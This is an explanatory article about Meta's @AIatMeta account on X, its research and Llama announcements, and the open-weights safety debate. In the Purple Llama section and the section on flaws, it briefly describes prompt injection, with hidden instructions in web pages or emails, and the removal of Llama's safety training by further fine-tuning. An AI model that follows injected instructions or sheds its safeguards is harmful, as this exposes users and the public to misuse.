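# AI at Meta on X: the account that announces Meta's AI research and models

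## What the account is and who speaks through it

@AIatMeta is Meta's official account on X (formerly Twitter) for announcing its work in artificial intelligence. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has run an AI research laboratory since 2013. Meta's staff use the account to publicise new papers, models, datasets and programming tools, mostly to researchers, software developers and companies choosing a model to build on. The posts are short and usually link to something longer on Meta's websites.

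The account interests people beyond Meta's customers because of Llama, the family of language models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. Meta let outsiders download these models and run them on their own computers, while OpenAI and Google did not offer their best models for download. Meta used the account to announce each release and to argue for this policy, and people who worry about the dangers of AI disputed the argument.

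The news aggregator Digg stored a copy of the account's X profile on 2 September 2026. It shows 841,500 followers, including leading researchers at rival laboratories, so the account's posts reach many of the people best placed to judge them. These researchers have professional reasons to watch Meta's work, and following the account does not imply that they endorse it.

### Handles

This account has probably had three handles: @facebookai, then @MetaAI, then @AIatMeta. An X account keeps its followers and old posts when its owner changes the handle. Meta seems never to have published a dated notice of either change, so the dates have to come from indirect evidence.

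The name @MetaAI is almost certainly no older than 28 October 2021, the day Facebook renamed itself Meta. Fortune's *A few companies made Facebook's Meta rebrand moment all about them* (2021) reproduces dated jokes that other brands posted on Twitter within hours of the change. Facebook's AI staff had previously posted as @facebookai, and they most likely renamed that account soon after the rebrand instead of starting a new one. The account's age, worked out below, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

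The evidence for the switch to @AIatMeta is better because journalists who embed a post normally paste in its text with the author's current name and handle, and a later renaming doesn't change the pasted text. Embedded copies of the announcement of Code Llama, a model for writing computer code, are signed @MetaAI. Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023) dates that release to 24 August 2023. The earliest known copy signed "AI at Meta (@AIatMeta)" is in a story on the news site Coinspeaker about a system that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Meta's *Toward a real-time decoding of images from brain activity* (2023) dates the announcement of that system to 18 October 2023. The account was therefore renamed in the eight weeks between the two announcements.

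During those eight weeks, at its Connect conference on 27 September, Meta (2023) launched a chatbot called Meta AI. The Decoder's *Chats, images, assistants* (2023) described it as the company's competitor to ChatGPT and explained that users summoned it inside Meta's apps by typing "@MetaAI", the same handle the research account had been using on X. Meta may well have changed the research account's handle to make way for the chatbot, but it has given no public reason for the change, and the timing is the only evidence.

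Old material is easy to misread because Meta has used the name "Meta AI" for both its research organisation and its chatbot. In an article from 2022, the name means the research organisation, but from late September 2023 it usually means the chatbot. Meta's *Introducing Emu Video and Emu Edit, our latest generative AI research milestones* (2023), published that November, uses the newer sense when it mentions an image feature "within Meta AI" and then calls Meta AI an assistant.

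Similar confusion arose in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, a personal software agent that carries out tasks for its user. The agent's X account is @Muse, separate from @AIatMeta. @Muse used to belong to the English rock band Muse, which now posts as @museband. Engadget's *Muse, the band, lost its social media handles to Muse* (2026) reported that the first posts about the agent by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, apparently tagged the band. A handle in an old post therefore doesn't reliably show who owned it at the time.

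### The age of the account

Each X account also has a number that stays the same when the handle changes. The number for @AIatMeta is 1034844617261248512, and the account's creation date can be worked out from it.

Twitter designed the numbering scheme, called Snowflake, in 2010. Twitter's *Announcing Snowflake* explains that the company needed to produce tens of thousands of identifiers a second on many machines without coordinating between them. The identifiers also had to fit into 64 bits and sort roughly by time. Each one combines a timestamp, the number of the machine that issued it, and a counter that separates identifiers issued by that machine in the same instant. The scheme began with posts, but Twitter's developer page *So what is Snowflake?* lists users among the things that receive such numbers. Accounts from the early years have much shorter numbers, such as 819797 for a user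 in the page's sample data from October 2010.

The machine number and the counter take up the last 22 binary digits. Dividing by 2^22, which is 4,194,304, and dropping the remainder strips them off and leaves the timestamp:

1034844617261248512 ÷ 4194304 = 246726183238, remainder 1372160

The timestamp counts milliseconds from a starting point that Twitter chose in November 2010. Computers conventionally count from the beginning of 1970, so the gap between the two has to go back in:

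246726183238 + 1288834974657 = 1535561157895

The result, read as milliseconds since 1 January 1970, is 29 August 2018, at about 16:46 Universal Time. The remainder provides a small check because it is exactly 335 × 4,096, which stands for machine 335 with its counter at zero. A zero counter is expected from a machine issuing account numbers at a modest pace, but would appear in only about one in 4,000 arbitrary 19-digit numbers.

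This date is a calculation, and Meta has not confirmed it. It also gives only when somebody registered the account, which could have sat unused for a while. Still, the account is three years older than the name Meta, so it must have started under another handle.

### Who "we" are

Posts from @AIatMeta carry no personal signature. They say "we", and the part of Meta behind that word has changed over the years.

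At first, the posts came mostly from FAIR, the fundamental research group that the company founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. FAIR works much like a university department with a very large computing budget. Its members publish papers, often with their code and models. Meta's *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023), written for the group's tenth anniversary, credits it with Segment Anything, a model that picks out the objects in an image, and with translation systems covering a hundred or more languages. It also praises the group's "freedom to conduct exploratory research". A company is unlikely to air doubts about its own laboratory in an anniversary tribute, but the list of published work is easy to check.

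FAIR researchers made the first Llama. From Llama 2 on, the work was done by a generative AI group that Meta had set up in 2023 to turn such research into products. The anniversary post describes this handover more flatteringly, presenting the consumer features of autumn 2023 as the culmination of earlier research that the generative AI and product teams had built on. The account announced both FAIR's scientific papers and models meant to win over developers under one name and in much the same tone, even though they came from groups with different aims.

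In mid-2025 Zuckerberg combined the research and product groups into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Its head is Alexandr Wang, who previously ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. MSL builds the Muse models, which succeeded Llama in April 2026. Meta rewrote the account's profile text that year.

Executives' personal accounts are separate from the company's, although news reports often conflate them. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argued on X for years with people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, in blunter language than any corporate account would use. Those posts show what one very senior scientist thought, but they don't establish what Meta had decided. Zuckerberg's statements are stronger evidence of policy because he controls the company, and Wang's are somewhat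 stronger evidence where the Muse models are concerned. All three have argued and speculated more freely than the people who write for @AIatMeta, whose job is mainly to make announcements.

### Weights, and what "open" can mean

Much of what Meta has announced through the account involves a few terms that people, including Meta, use loosely. A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking its developer and can alter it, for instance by training it further on new material. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else has to use the developer's app or pay to connect their own software to the model. A model has open weights if anyone may download them.

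Muse Spark has been both closed and open. When Meta introduced it in April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described it as "hosted, not open weights". People could talk to it on Meta's website after logging in with a Facebook or Instagram account, and a few selected customers could connect their own programs to it. The model was closed because it ran on Meta's computers, where Meta could change or withdraw it at any time. Later that year, with Apple as a partner, Meta released a Muse Spark model with open weights that people can run on their own machines. Meta has no practical way to recall copies of those weights.

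Stratechery's *Meta AI*, a page of business commentary on the company, calls the released version an "open source model". That is acceptable in everyday usage, but the standard definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, is considerably stricter. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Downloadable weights do not guarantee this. The licence may forbid some uses, and without the training code and a proper description of the training data, an outsider can run the model but has trouble studying how it was made. Meta has long called its Llama models open source, and the Open Source Initiative is among those who object.

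### Reading the posts today

Visitors who have not logged in to X can usually open a single post if they have its address, but they cannot scroll back through years of an account's history or follow the replies. Many readers therefore depend on copies elsewhere. Thread Reader App, an independent website, joins a chain of posts into one page at a user's request. Digg stores profiles and some posts, and news articles preserve the posts their writers embedded.

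All of these copies are selective. People saved the posts they thought worth keeping, which favours big launches over routine notices and corrections. The copies generally lack the replies, so a reader sees Meta's claim without the objections other researchers may have posted. They often lack pictures and video too, and may miss later edits and deletions. The absence of a copy is weak evidence that Meta never wrote a post.

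The brain-activity announcement of October 2023 shows how much a copy can lose. Coinspeaker's copy has a few sentences, then the words "More details" and an arrow pointing down to further posts that it does not include. It also lacks the post's moving images, which showed the picture a volunteer saw for about a second and the version the system produced from magnetic measurements of the brain. Meta's own page on the research supplies much of what is missing, including the measuring technique, magnetoencephalography, which takes thousands of readings a second from outside the skull. The page also confirms that the copy is accurate, because both contain the phrase "the unfolding of visual representations in the brain with an unprecedented temporal resolution". Either the post or the page was evidently based on the other.

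That makes Meta's website the best place to check a post, and Meta's index of AI news lists articles by date, so the right one is easier to find. The index mixes research with advertising. Its entries for December 2024 include one on Spotify's use of Llama for music recommendations and another on a farming company that works with one of FAIR's image models. Meta also sometimes updates articles after publishing them. The page on Code Llama still bears its original date in August 2023 but now opens with news of a larger version that Meta added the following January. An undated copy of such a page can make it seem that Meta announced everything at once.

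When a post says that Meta is releasing a model, a reader can check more directly by looking for the files. Meta publishes many of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Meta's page there is also called "AI at Meta", and one stored copy of it lists 2,059 models, whose addresses still begin with "facebook". The Llama models are on a separate page called "meta-llama", so a reader who searches only the main page could wrongly conclude that Meta never released them.

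## How it announced research and Llama models, 2022 to 2024

Thread Reader App's page for the account, as stored in February 2026, has 20 threads. Nine are from 2022, all about research, and one is from 2023. Eight are from 2024, seven of them about Llama. The two from 2025 announce Llama 4 and an image model called DINOv3. Readers chose which threads to save, so the threads give a fair idea of how Meta wrote its announcements in different years, but not of how often it posted on each subject.

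### Research threads in 2022

In 2022, when the account was still @MetaAI, a typical announcement was a short thread of numbered posts. Meta gave the main result, added a figure, and linked to a blog post or paper with the details. This format resembles a paper's abstract, and it encourages the writer to summarize a lot of work with one number.

In July 2022, for example, Meta announced NLLB-200 (short for "No Language Left Behind"), a model that translates between 200 languages, many of which earlier systems handled badly or not at all. Meta claimed that its BLEU scores averaged 44% higher than those of the best previous system.

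BLEU is an automatic score for translations. A program takes the machine's output and a human translation of the same text, and counts how many of the machine's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the human version. In its usual form the score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. BP is a factor that lowers the score if the output is too short. A good translation that happens to use different words scores poorly, so BLEU is more useful for comparing two systems on the same text than for judging whether either is good enough to rely on. The NLLB team calculated the 44% with a variant, spBLEU, which counts fragments of words and therefore also works for languages written without spaces.

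The 44% comes from a test on 101 languages, about half the number in the headline. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, give these averages, from which the percentages follow:

| Direction of translation | Best earlier system (spBLEU) | NLLB-200 (spBLEU) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between two other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
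| All directions | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

The gain is between seven and eight points in every row. The percentage gain is much larger for pairs without English because their scores started so low, and those pairs make up 9,900 of the 10,100 possible directions among 101 languages. So 44% is correct as an average, but someone translating to or from English should have expected an improvement of roughly a quarter.

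On its web page about the project, Meta gave the 44% figure in the summary at the top without its scope, and named the 101-language test only further down. Meta disclosed more in the paper, including a comparison with commercial systems on Indian languages. Google Translate scored higher than NLLB-200 from English into all ten languages for which the team had both scores, while NLLB-200 scored higher in the opposite direction.

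Some researchers who build translation tools for African languages thought the publicity was damaging. In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) argued that funders who believe Meta has solved the problem will stop supporting small local organisations. They also tested an NLLB model on everyday sentences in Twi, a language of Ghana. Translating from English, it scored 1.71 or 8.12, depending on which of two dialect settings they chose, while Google Translate scored 15.6. The test is weaker evidence than it looks because they used a compressed model with 600 million parameters, and the full model has 54.5 billion. Two of the three researchers also worked for organisations that compete with Meta for attention and money.

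Their criticism of the data is stronger. Nearly half of the Amharic sentences in the training set came with a web address, and about a fifth of those sentences came from just eight sites. Hadgu and colleagues found no human-written Amharic on any of them, and inferred that the model had learned from other machines' translations. The test data may also have problems. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues examined four languages in FLORES+, a later benchmark from the same series, and found that many translations fell below its advertised 90% quality standard.

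Meta wrote a more cautious thread for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it launched on 5 August 2022, and turned to safety in the second post. The public could talk to the bot on a website, and the bot could search the internet for things to say. Meta's accompanying blog post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), presents it as the first publicly available chatbot with 175 billion parameters, "complete with model weights". Anyone could download the smaller versions, but the bottom of the same page has a link for requesting access to the largest model, which Meta would grant to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories.

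The bot was soon repeating anti-Semitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that it also claimed to be a plumber. Meta kept the demonstration online. Joelle Pineau, who then led FAIR, added a note to the blog post calling the offensive replies "painful" and defending public tests as the way to build better systems. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate, in feedback covering 260,000 messages. That would be fewer than 300 messages. The true rate could be a good deal higher, because only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, and people who had goaded the bot into saying something vile had little reason to report it.

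Meta had also promised to share what it learned, and it did. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues released more than six million utterances from the demonstration, with identifying details removed. This let outside researchers study how the public had treated the bot.

### Galactica

Meta was less patient three months later with Galactica, a language model for scientists. It launched the model on 15 November 2022 together with Papers with Code, a Meta-owned website that links research papers to their software. The training data included 48 million papers, textbooks and similar items. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta advertised that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles", write scientific code and more. The paper *Galactica* (Taylor et al., 2022) presents the results as evidence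 that language models could become a new interface for science.

Scientists who tried it found that it wrote fluent text containing invented facts. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) collected their complaints. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, got citations of papers that do not exist. His main worry was that fluent but false text would slip into real submissions, where other authors would cite it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an encyclopedia article about himself and judged 85% of it wrong. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters.

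These were individual trials, and nobody had measured how often Galactica was wrong. But even occasional fake references are a serious problem in a tool meant to help people search the literature, because users have to check every reference.

The demonstration was offline by 17 November, its third day. The notice came from @paperswithcode, not @MetaAI, so someone who followed only the main account could easily have seen the launch and missed the notice. When Vice asked for comment, Meta directed the reporter to it. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), on the news site Voicebot, preserves the text. Papers with Code thanked the community for its feedback, without saying what the feedback was, and explained that it had "paused the demo for now" but that researchers could still get the models.

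LeCun was more forthcoming on his personal account, arguing that Galactica was a demonstration, not a finished product, and that it would help scientists the way driver assistance helps a motorist. That reasonably describes how a careful person might use it, but it fits poorly with advertising the model as a way to generate encyclopedia articles, and critics were mostly worried about people who would not be careful. The Decoder fairly pointed out that comparable language models could already be downloaded, so stopping work on Galactica would not prevent the misuse that critics feared.

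### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta offered no public chatbot with its next big language model, LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, describes models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, meant for researchers who could not afford to train their own. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

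Meta announced the release in academic language. It attributed the release to its "commitment to open science", and Zuckerberg, writing on Facebook and Instagram, said the company was "committed to this open model of research", as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023) reported. In the blog post, Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" the model, though it did not use the phrase "open source". Even "publicly releasing" is hard to reconcile with the conditions further down the page. The licence forbade commercial use, and researchers had to apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta had set nearly the same conditions for the largest BlenderBot.

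The arrangement lasted about a week before somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Copies then appeared on websites including Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted by Boughedda, a spokesperson said that the model was not accessible to everyone and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

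Meta also tried to get copies removed. GitHub's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) reproduces a request that a representative sent on Meta's behalf on 20 March. Because the sender alleged that all or most copies of the repository infringed as much as the original, GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. Such requests depend on a host that will comply, so they do little about BitTorrent downloads, which have no central host. By then the model had been circulating for more than two weeks.

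In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023), from Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They also thought Meta's vetting of applicants had been minimal. Better vetting might have delayed a leak, but a single approved person could still have caused one.

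### From "open science" to "open source"

Meta dropped the research-only condition with Llama 2 in July 2023. It described the model as open source and free for both research and commercial use, so the announcement was now addressed to businesses as much as to laboratories. The NLLB and Galactica teams had both written in 2022 that they were open-sourcing their models, but with Llama 2 the term "open source" became part of the pitch for a commercial platform.

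The wording varied after that. In April 2024 the account introduced Llama 3 as the most capable "openly available" language model to date, a more accurate description because it means only that people can get the model. Three months later, Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) used "openly accessible", "openly available" and "open source" for the same release. The account's post that day put "open source" in its most prominent position.

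### The Llama 3.1 post, line by line

Thread Reader App's copy of the thread from 23 July 2024 begins with the slogan that, starting that day, "open source is leading the way". Meta used almost the same phrase in its blog post, where it also admitted that open models had mostly trailed closed ones until then. Taken literally, the slogan claims that an open model had overtaken the closed ones, but Meta gave evidence only that its largest new model, with 405 billion parameters, had roughly caught up.

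Meta was more careful in the comparison that follows, writing that the 405B model rivals the leading closed models in general knowledge, mathematics, the use of software tools and translation. The blog post names the rivals as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and says Meta's own tests included over 150 benchmark datasets and comparisons by human judges. The claim was probably fair. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, said in an interview for Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* that Llama was beating its rivals on some measures and was "just in range" on others. Platformer also found developers on Hacker News who put the model at or near GPT-4o's level, though they had had it for only a few hours.

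The announcement then listed more than 25 partners, including Amazon, Nvidia, Databricks and Google Cloud. They mattered because the main practical obstacle to using the model was the hardware it needed. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so 405 billion of them fill about 810 gigabytes. The eight Nvidia H100 chips in a standard server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Meta therefore also prepared a version with one byte per parameter, about 405 gigabytes, which fits on one such server. Few developers own even one, so most would rent access from a partner, much as they would with a closed model, but they could choose among competing hosts or move to their own machines later.

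The download link was the biggest change since February 2023, when Meta's link had led to an application form for researchers. With Llama 3.1, anyone who accepted the licence could download the files from Meta's site or Hugging Face. Platformer pointed out that Meta could no longer control the model after that.

In a follow-up post, Meta said it had trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using more than 16,000 H100 chips. The largest LLaMA of 2023 had used 1.4 trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the new model took about 67 times as much. These figures give an idea of the cost of training, but not of where the training data came from. Meta had named its sources for the first LLaMA, including Wikipedia, GitHub and Project Gutenberg. In the Llama 3.1 blog post, it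 described more careful filtering but named no datasets. Meta called Llama 3.1 open source, yet it disclosed less about the training data than it had for the first LLaMA, which it had called open science.

Meta also did not mention in the thread that the licence had limits, such as requiring the very largest companies to get separate permission. In the blog post, it mentioned the licence only to announce that developers could now use Llama's output to improve other models. Readers had to open the licence itself to learn its limits.

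Meta treated risk similarly, but here the further reading was worthwhile. The blog post described "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, and linked to another page about safety, but gave no findings. Meta had already said, in its account of its work on Llama 3, that it tested for help with weapons, cyber attacks and child exploitation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a long research paper published on the same day as the thread, gave the results. Meta's researchers had tested whether people planning cyber, chemical or biological attacks did better with the model than with the internet alone, and found no significant difference. This was the most relevant evidence Meta had that giving the weights away was safe, a policy Zuckerberg defended in a letter that same day, but it was in neither the thread nor the blog post.

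In September, the account announced Llama 3.2, which included models small enough to run on a phone and the first Llama models that could interpret images. As it had with earlier models, Meta presented the image models as competitive with closed ones.

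## The open-source message in the AI safety debate

Meta defended its policy of releasing Llama's weights with four arguments. It said that outsiders would find flaws its own staff had missed, that people outside a few big companies would gain some control over the technology, that American models rather than Chinese ones would become the world's standard, and that Meta would benefit as a business. Any of these arguments could be wrong even if the others were right, so they are best judged separately.

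Meta (2023) made the first two arguments when it announced Llama 2 in July 2023, and repeated the first that October in its response to the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Zuckerberg (2023) added the third in Washington in September 2023. He said it was better for American companies to set the standard because they could work with their government, and noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. All four arguments appear in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the day Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

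The account itself praised openness but gave far fewer reasons for it. CryptoSlate's *Meta opens AI model up for commercial use with Llama 2* quotes a Twitter post from the Llama 2 launch without naming the account, though it was almost certainly @MetaAI. The post expresses a belief in "an open approach with broad accessibility", a short version of the second argument. The Llama 3.1 thread a year later included the slogan about open source leading the way. Neither the quoted post nor the copy of the thread mentions security flaws, foreign rivals or Meta's profits, although CryptoSlate shortened the post.

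### Finding flaws and fixing them

In the Llama 2 announcement, Meta wrote of open release that "we believe it's safer," arguing that thousands of developers would stress-test the model and report what broke. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called this "the wisdom of crowds" in GPB's launch report, *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence in the*. Meta (2024) later gave some evidence in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on these issues. It said that developers had sent in dozens of bug reports and requests after the Llama 2 release, which led to changes in the next generation. Earlier, outside researchers had found ways to make Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 remember false information, and Meta had made BlenderBot 3 more resistant.

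These benefits are real, but they went to the next model. When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source web browser, the developers publish a fix and most copies soon install it. Model weights that people have already downloaded don't update this way. Meta conceded in the same submission that it "can't issue patches" for an open model as a software company would. It also can't take the model back. People can undo a model's safety training by training it further, and Meta acknowledged that a capable developer could remove its guardrails. So public scrutiny mostly protects people who want a safe model and will switch to the improved one.

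Meta replied that closed models are less safe than they look, because criminals who find a weakness in one are unlikely to tell the developer, and thieves or careless employees may let the weights out anyway. That is a fair warning, but a developer can make theft less likely, whereas publishing the weights makes their spread certain. Meta took the theft of its own unreleased models seriously, promising in its response to the UK summit to treat unreleased frontier weights as "core intellectual property" and to restrict them to staff who needed them (Meta, 2023).

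In the same response, Meta wrote only "See response above" under the heading for monitoring misuse after release. This referred to a list of ways for users to report bugs, bad output and breaches of the licence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, but Meta couldn't do that for copies it had given away.

Still, Meta never argued that every model should be open. It released only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, which generates speech and could help people impersonate others, and it did not release the system that reconstructs images from brain activity. Joelle Pineau said in an interview, reproduced in techyes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023), that when her researchers didn't know what harm a project might do, they released it to a smaller group. Meta and its critics therefore agreed that some models are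 too risky to release openly, but disagreed about whether Llama was one of them.

### Marginal risk

In a June 2023 letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that LLaMA had produced a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while ChatGPT had refused the same request. They thought that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively, at least for now, and asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the weights.

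Defenders of open weights usually answer such examples by pointing to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor first specifies a threat, then works out how serious it would be without the open model and what defences already exist. The next steps are to look for evidence that the model adds risk, judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and identify the assumptions behind the answer. Meta adopted the test in its submission to the NTIA, comparing open models with both older technology and closed models.

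The begging letter shows why the comparison matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang sends 10,000 identical messages and ten people pay. With a downloaded model, it writes a personal message to each target and 50 people pay. Ten of those frauds would have happened anyway, so the release caused at most 40. If the gang could have coaxed a closed model into writing messages that fooled 45 people, the open model adds only five victims. But if the closed model's developer would have noticed and shut the gang out after 20 victims, the open model adds 30. The number added depends largely on how well companies with closed models police their customers, which outsiders can rarely measure.

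Meta used phishing, which is closely related to this fraud, as its own example and concluded that language models do not necessarily increase the risk. It argued that criminals could already write such emails, but ignored the possibility that easily produced, personal messages deceive more people. It also argued that nobody is harmed until a recipient acts on an email, which is true of nearly all fraud and doesn't help predict how much of it there will be. Meta's stronger argument was that language models are also good at detecting phishing, though defenders could get much of that help from closed models too.

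The test has another weakness when a company applies it to successive releases. Each model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so many small additions can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. Defenders can fairly reply that it is no better to blame a release for harm that would have happened without it. An assessor could address both problems by judging the policy over several years as well as each model on its own.

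The NTIA took a similar view of the evidence in its report of 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. As Meta had wanted, it recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of powerful models' weights for the time being. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to collect and evaluate evidence, and to act if the risks grew. Officials had found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, which would also have deprived researchers and smaller companies of the benefits of open models. But they didn't think the evidence showed that restrictions would never be appropriate.

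### Who gains power

Zuckerberg argued in his letter that open models would stop a small number of companies from controlling AI. He said businesses could adapt a model to their own needs, keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its prices or rules. This part of the case is strong. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to anyone.

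People with bad intentions get the same independence. OpenAI, which had once released models openly itself, had come to regard the practice as "just not wise", a phrase quoted in the headline of Confino (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Zuckerberg answered that governments and large institutions have far more computing power than criminals, so if everybody has models of roughly the same generation, the side with more computers can keep the other in check. That is plausible for filtering spam, where a big company defends millions of people at once, but less convincing for a small hospital or a town's water supplier, which may have no security staff and could be harmed through a single unrepaired fault.

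Zuckerberg's argument about China had a similar difficulty. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from the Chinese government, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a portable drive. He thought the US would do better to build a strong open ecosystem with its allies. Meta warned in its submission to the NTIA that other countries would fill the vacuum if the US restricted open models.

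On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, and that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing heavily in its own. Pineau doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors.

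Meta was probably right about the military value of this model, and the report contains no evidence that the army had used it. But Meta had no means of enforcing its acceptable use rules against a Chinese military institute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted in July, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, that the rules would not stop people, especially those overseas and in China.

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, even though the US had not imposed the restrictions Meta warned about. This weakened both sides' arguments. American restraint probably would not have kept capable open models out of circulation for long, and Meta's releases had not secured the lead for American open models.

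### Meta's interest and the word "open source"

Meta gave commercial reasons for releasing Llama openly. Zuckerberg explained in the letter that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not rely on selling access to models for its income. He also recalled how Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta's apps, and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor again. He expected that if outsiders built on Llama, Meta would get better tools and cheaper hardware, as it had with earlier open projects. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) suspected that Meta, having come late to AI, wanted to undercut the leaders by giving a powerful model away.

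Both accounts can be true, and neither makes the models less useful. The motive matters more for predicting what Meta would do next, because a company that releases models for business reasons may stop if those reasons change. Meta told the NTIA that, with training costs rising, it might not make business sense to release some models "at first, or even at all". Zuckerberg was more cautious about openness in another letter in July 2025.

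The licence also reflected Meta's interests. According to Fortune (2023), any organisation whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out needed a separate licence from Meta. A start-up that grew past that size later would not need one, so the clause applied only to a few existing companies. Another clause forbade using Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models, a ban that Meta lifted with Llama 3.1. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than other leading models of the time.

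The Open Source Initiative objected to the label within days of the launch. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against particular people or groups, which the 700-million rule does, or against particular fields of activity, which the list of prohibited uses does. In October 2024 the Initiative also published a definition for AI systems, which Llama didn't meet either. That definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

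Meta argued that "open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software but not for AI, where weights, code and data raise different questions. It told the NTIA that, without a consensus, it took "open" to mean making models and weights available for research and commercial purposes. It also argued that publishing training data could expose personal information. This is a reasonable defence on the data, which ordinary software doesn't have, but it doesn't help with the 700-million rule, a commercial restriction that would stop even an ordinary software licence from counting as open source.

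The prohibited uses are a harder case, because Meta offered them as a safety measure. A licence that satisfied the Open Source Initiative could not forbid using the model to plan violence, though criminal law still would. The open-source label also had commercial value. Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023) noted that European lawmakers were still deciding whether to exempt open models from parts of the EU's AI Act. The final Act exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties, so which models count as open source also became a legal question.

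### Purple Llama and the AI Alliance

In December 2023, Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* introduced a project to help developers, with two initial tools. Llama Guard is a model that checks users' requests and another model's answers, and flags material that breaks a set of rules. CyberSec Eval is a set of tests that measure, among other things, how often a model writes insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack.

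Simon Willison (2023) pointed out in *Announcing Purple Llama* that Meta's accompanying guide mentioned prompt injection only once, and described it incorrectly. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will later read, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Llama Guard also has a limit that better documentation couldn't remove, because it runs separately from the main model. A business can install it to protect its customers, but somebody who downloads Llama to do harm will leave it out.

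Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in the same week, with more than 50 founding companies, universities and other organizations. Members planned to develop shared tests and safety tools, and to make the case for open AI to governments. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not join. The alliance made it harder to dismiss openness as one company's marketing, but many of its members sold chips, computing or services that free models would make more valuable.

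### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

The debate in 2023 and 2024 lacked measurements. Researchers have since begun to measure how long open models take to match closed ones at cyber attacks, where an unmonitored copy of a model could do obvious damage. Most of the models they test are Chinese, but the results apply to anyone who releases weights.

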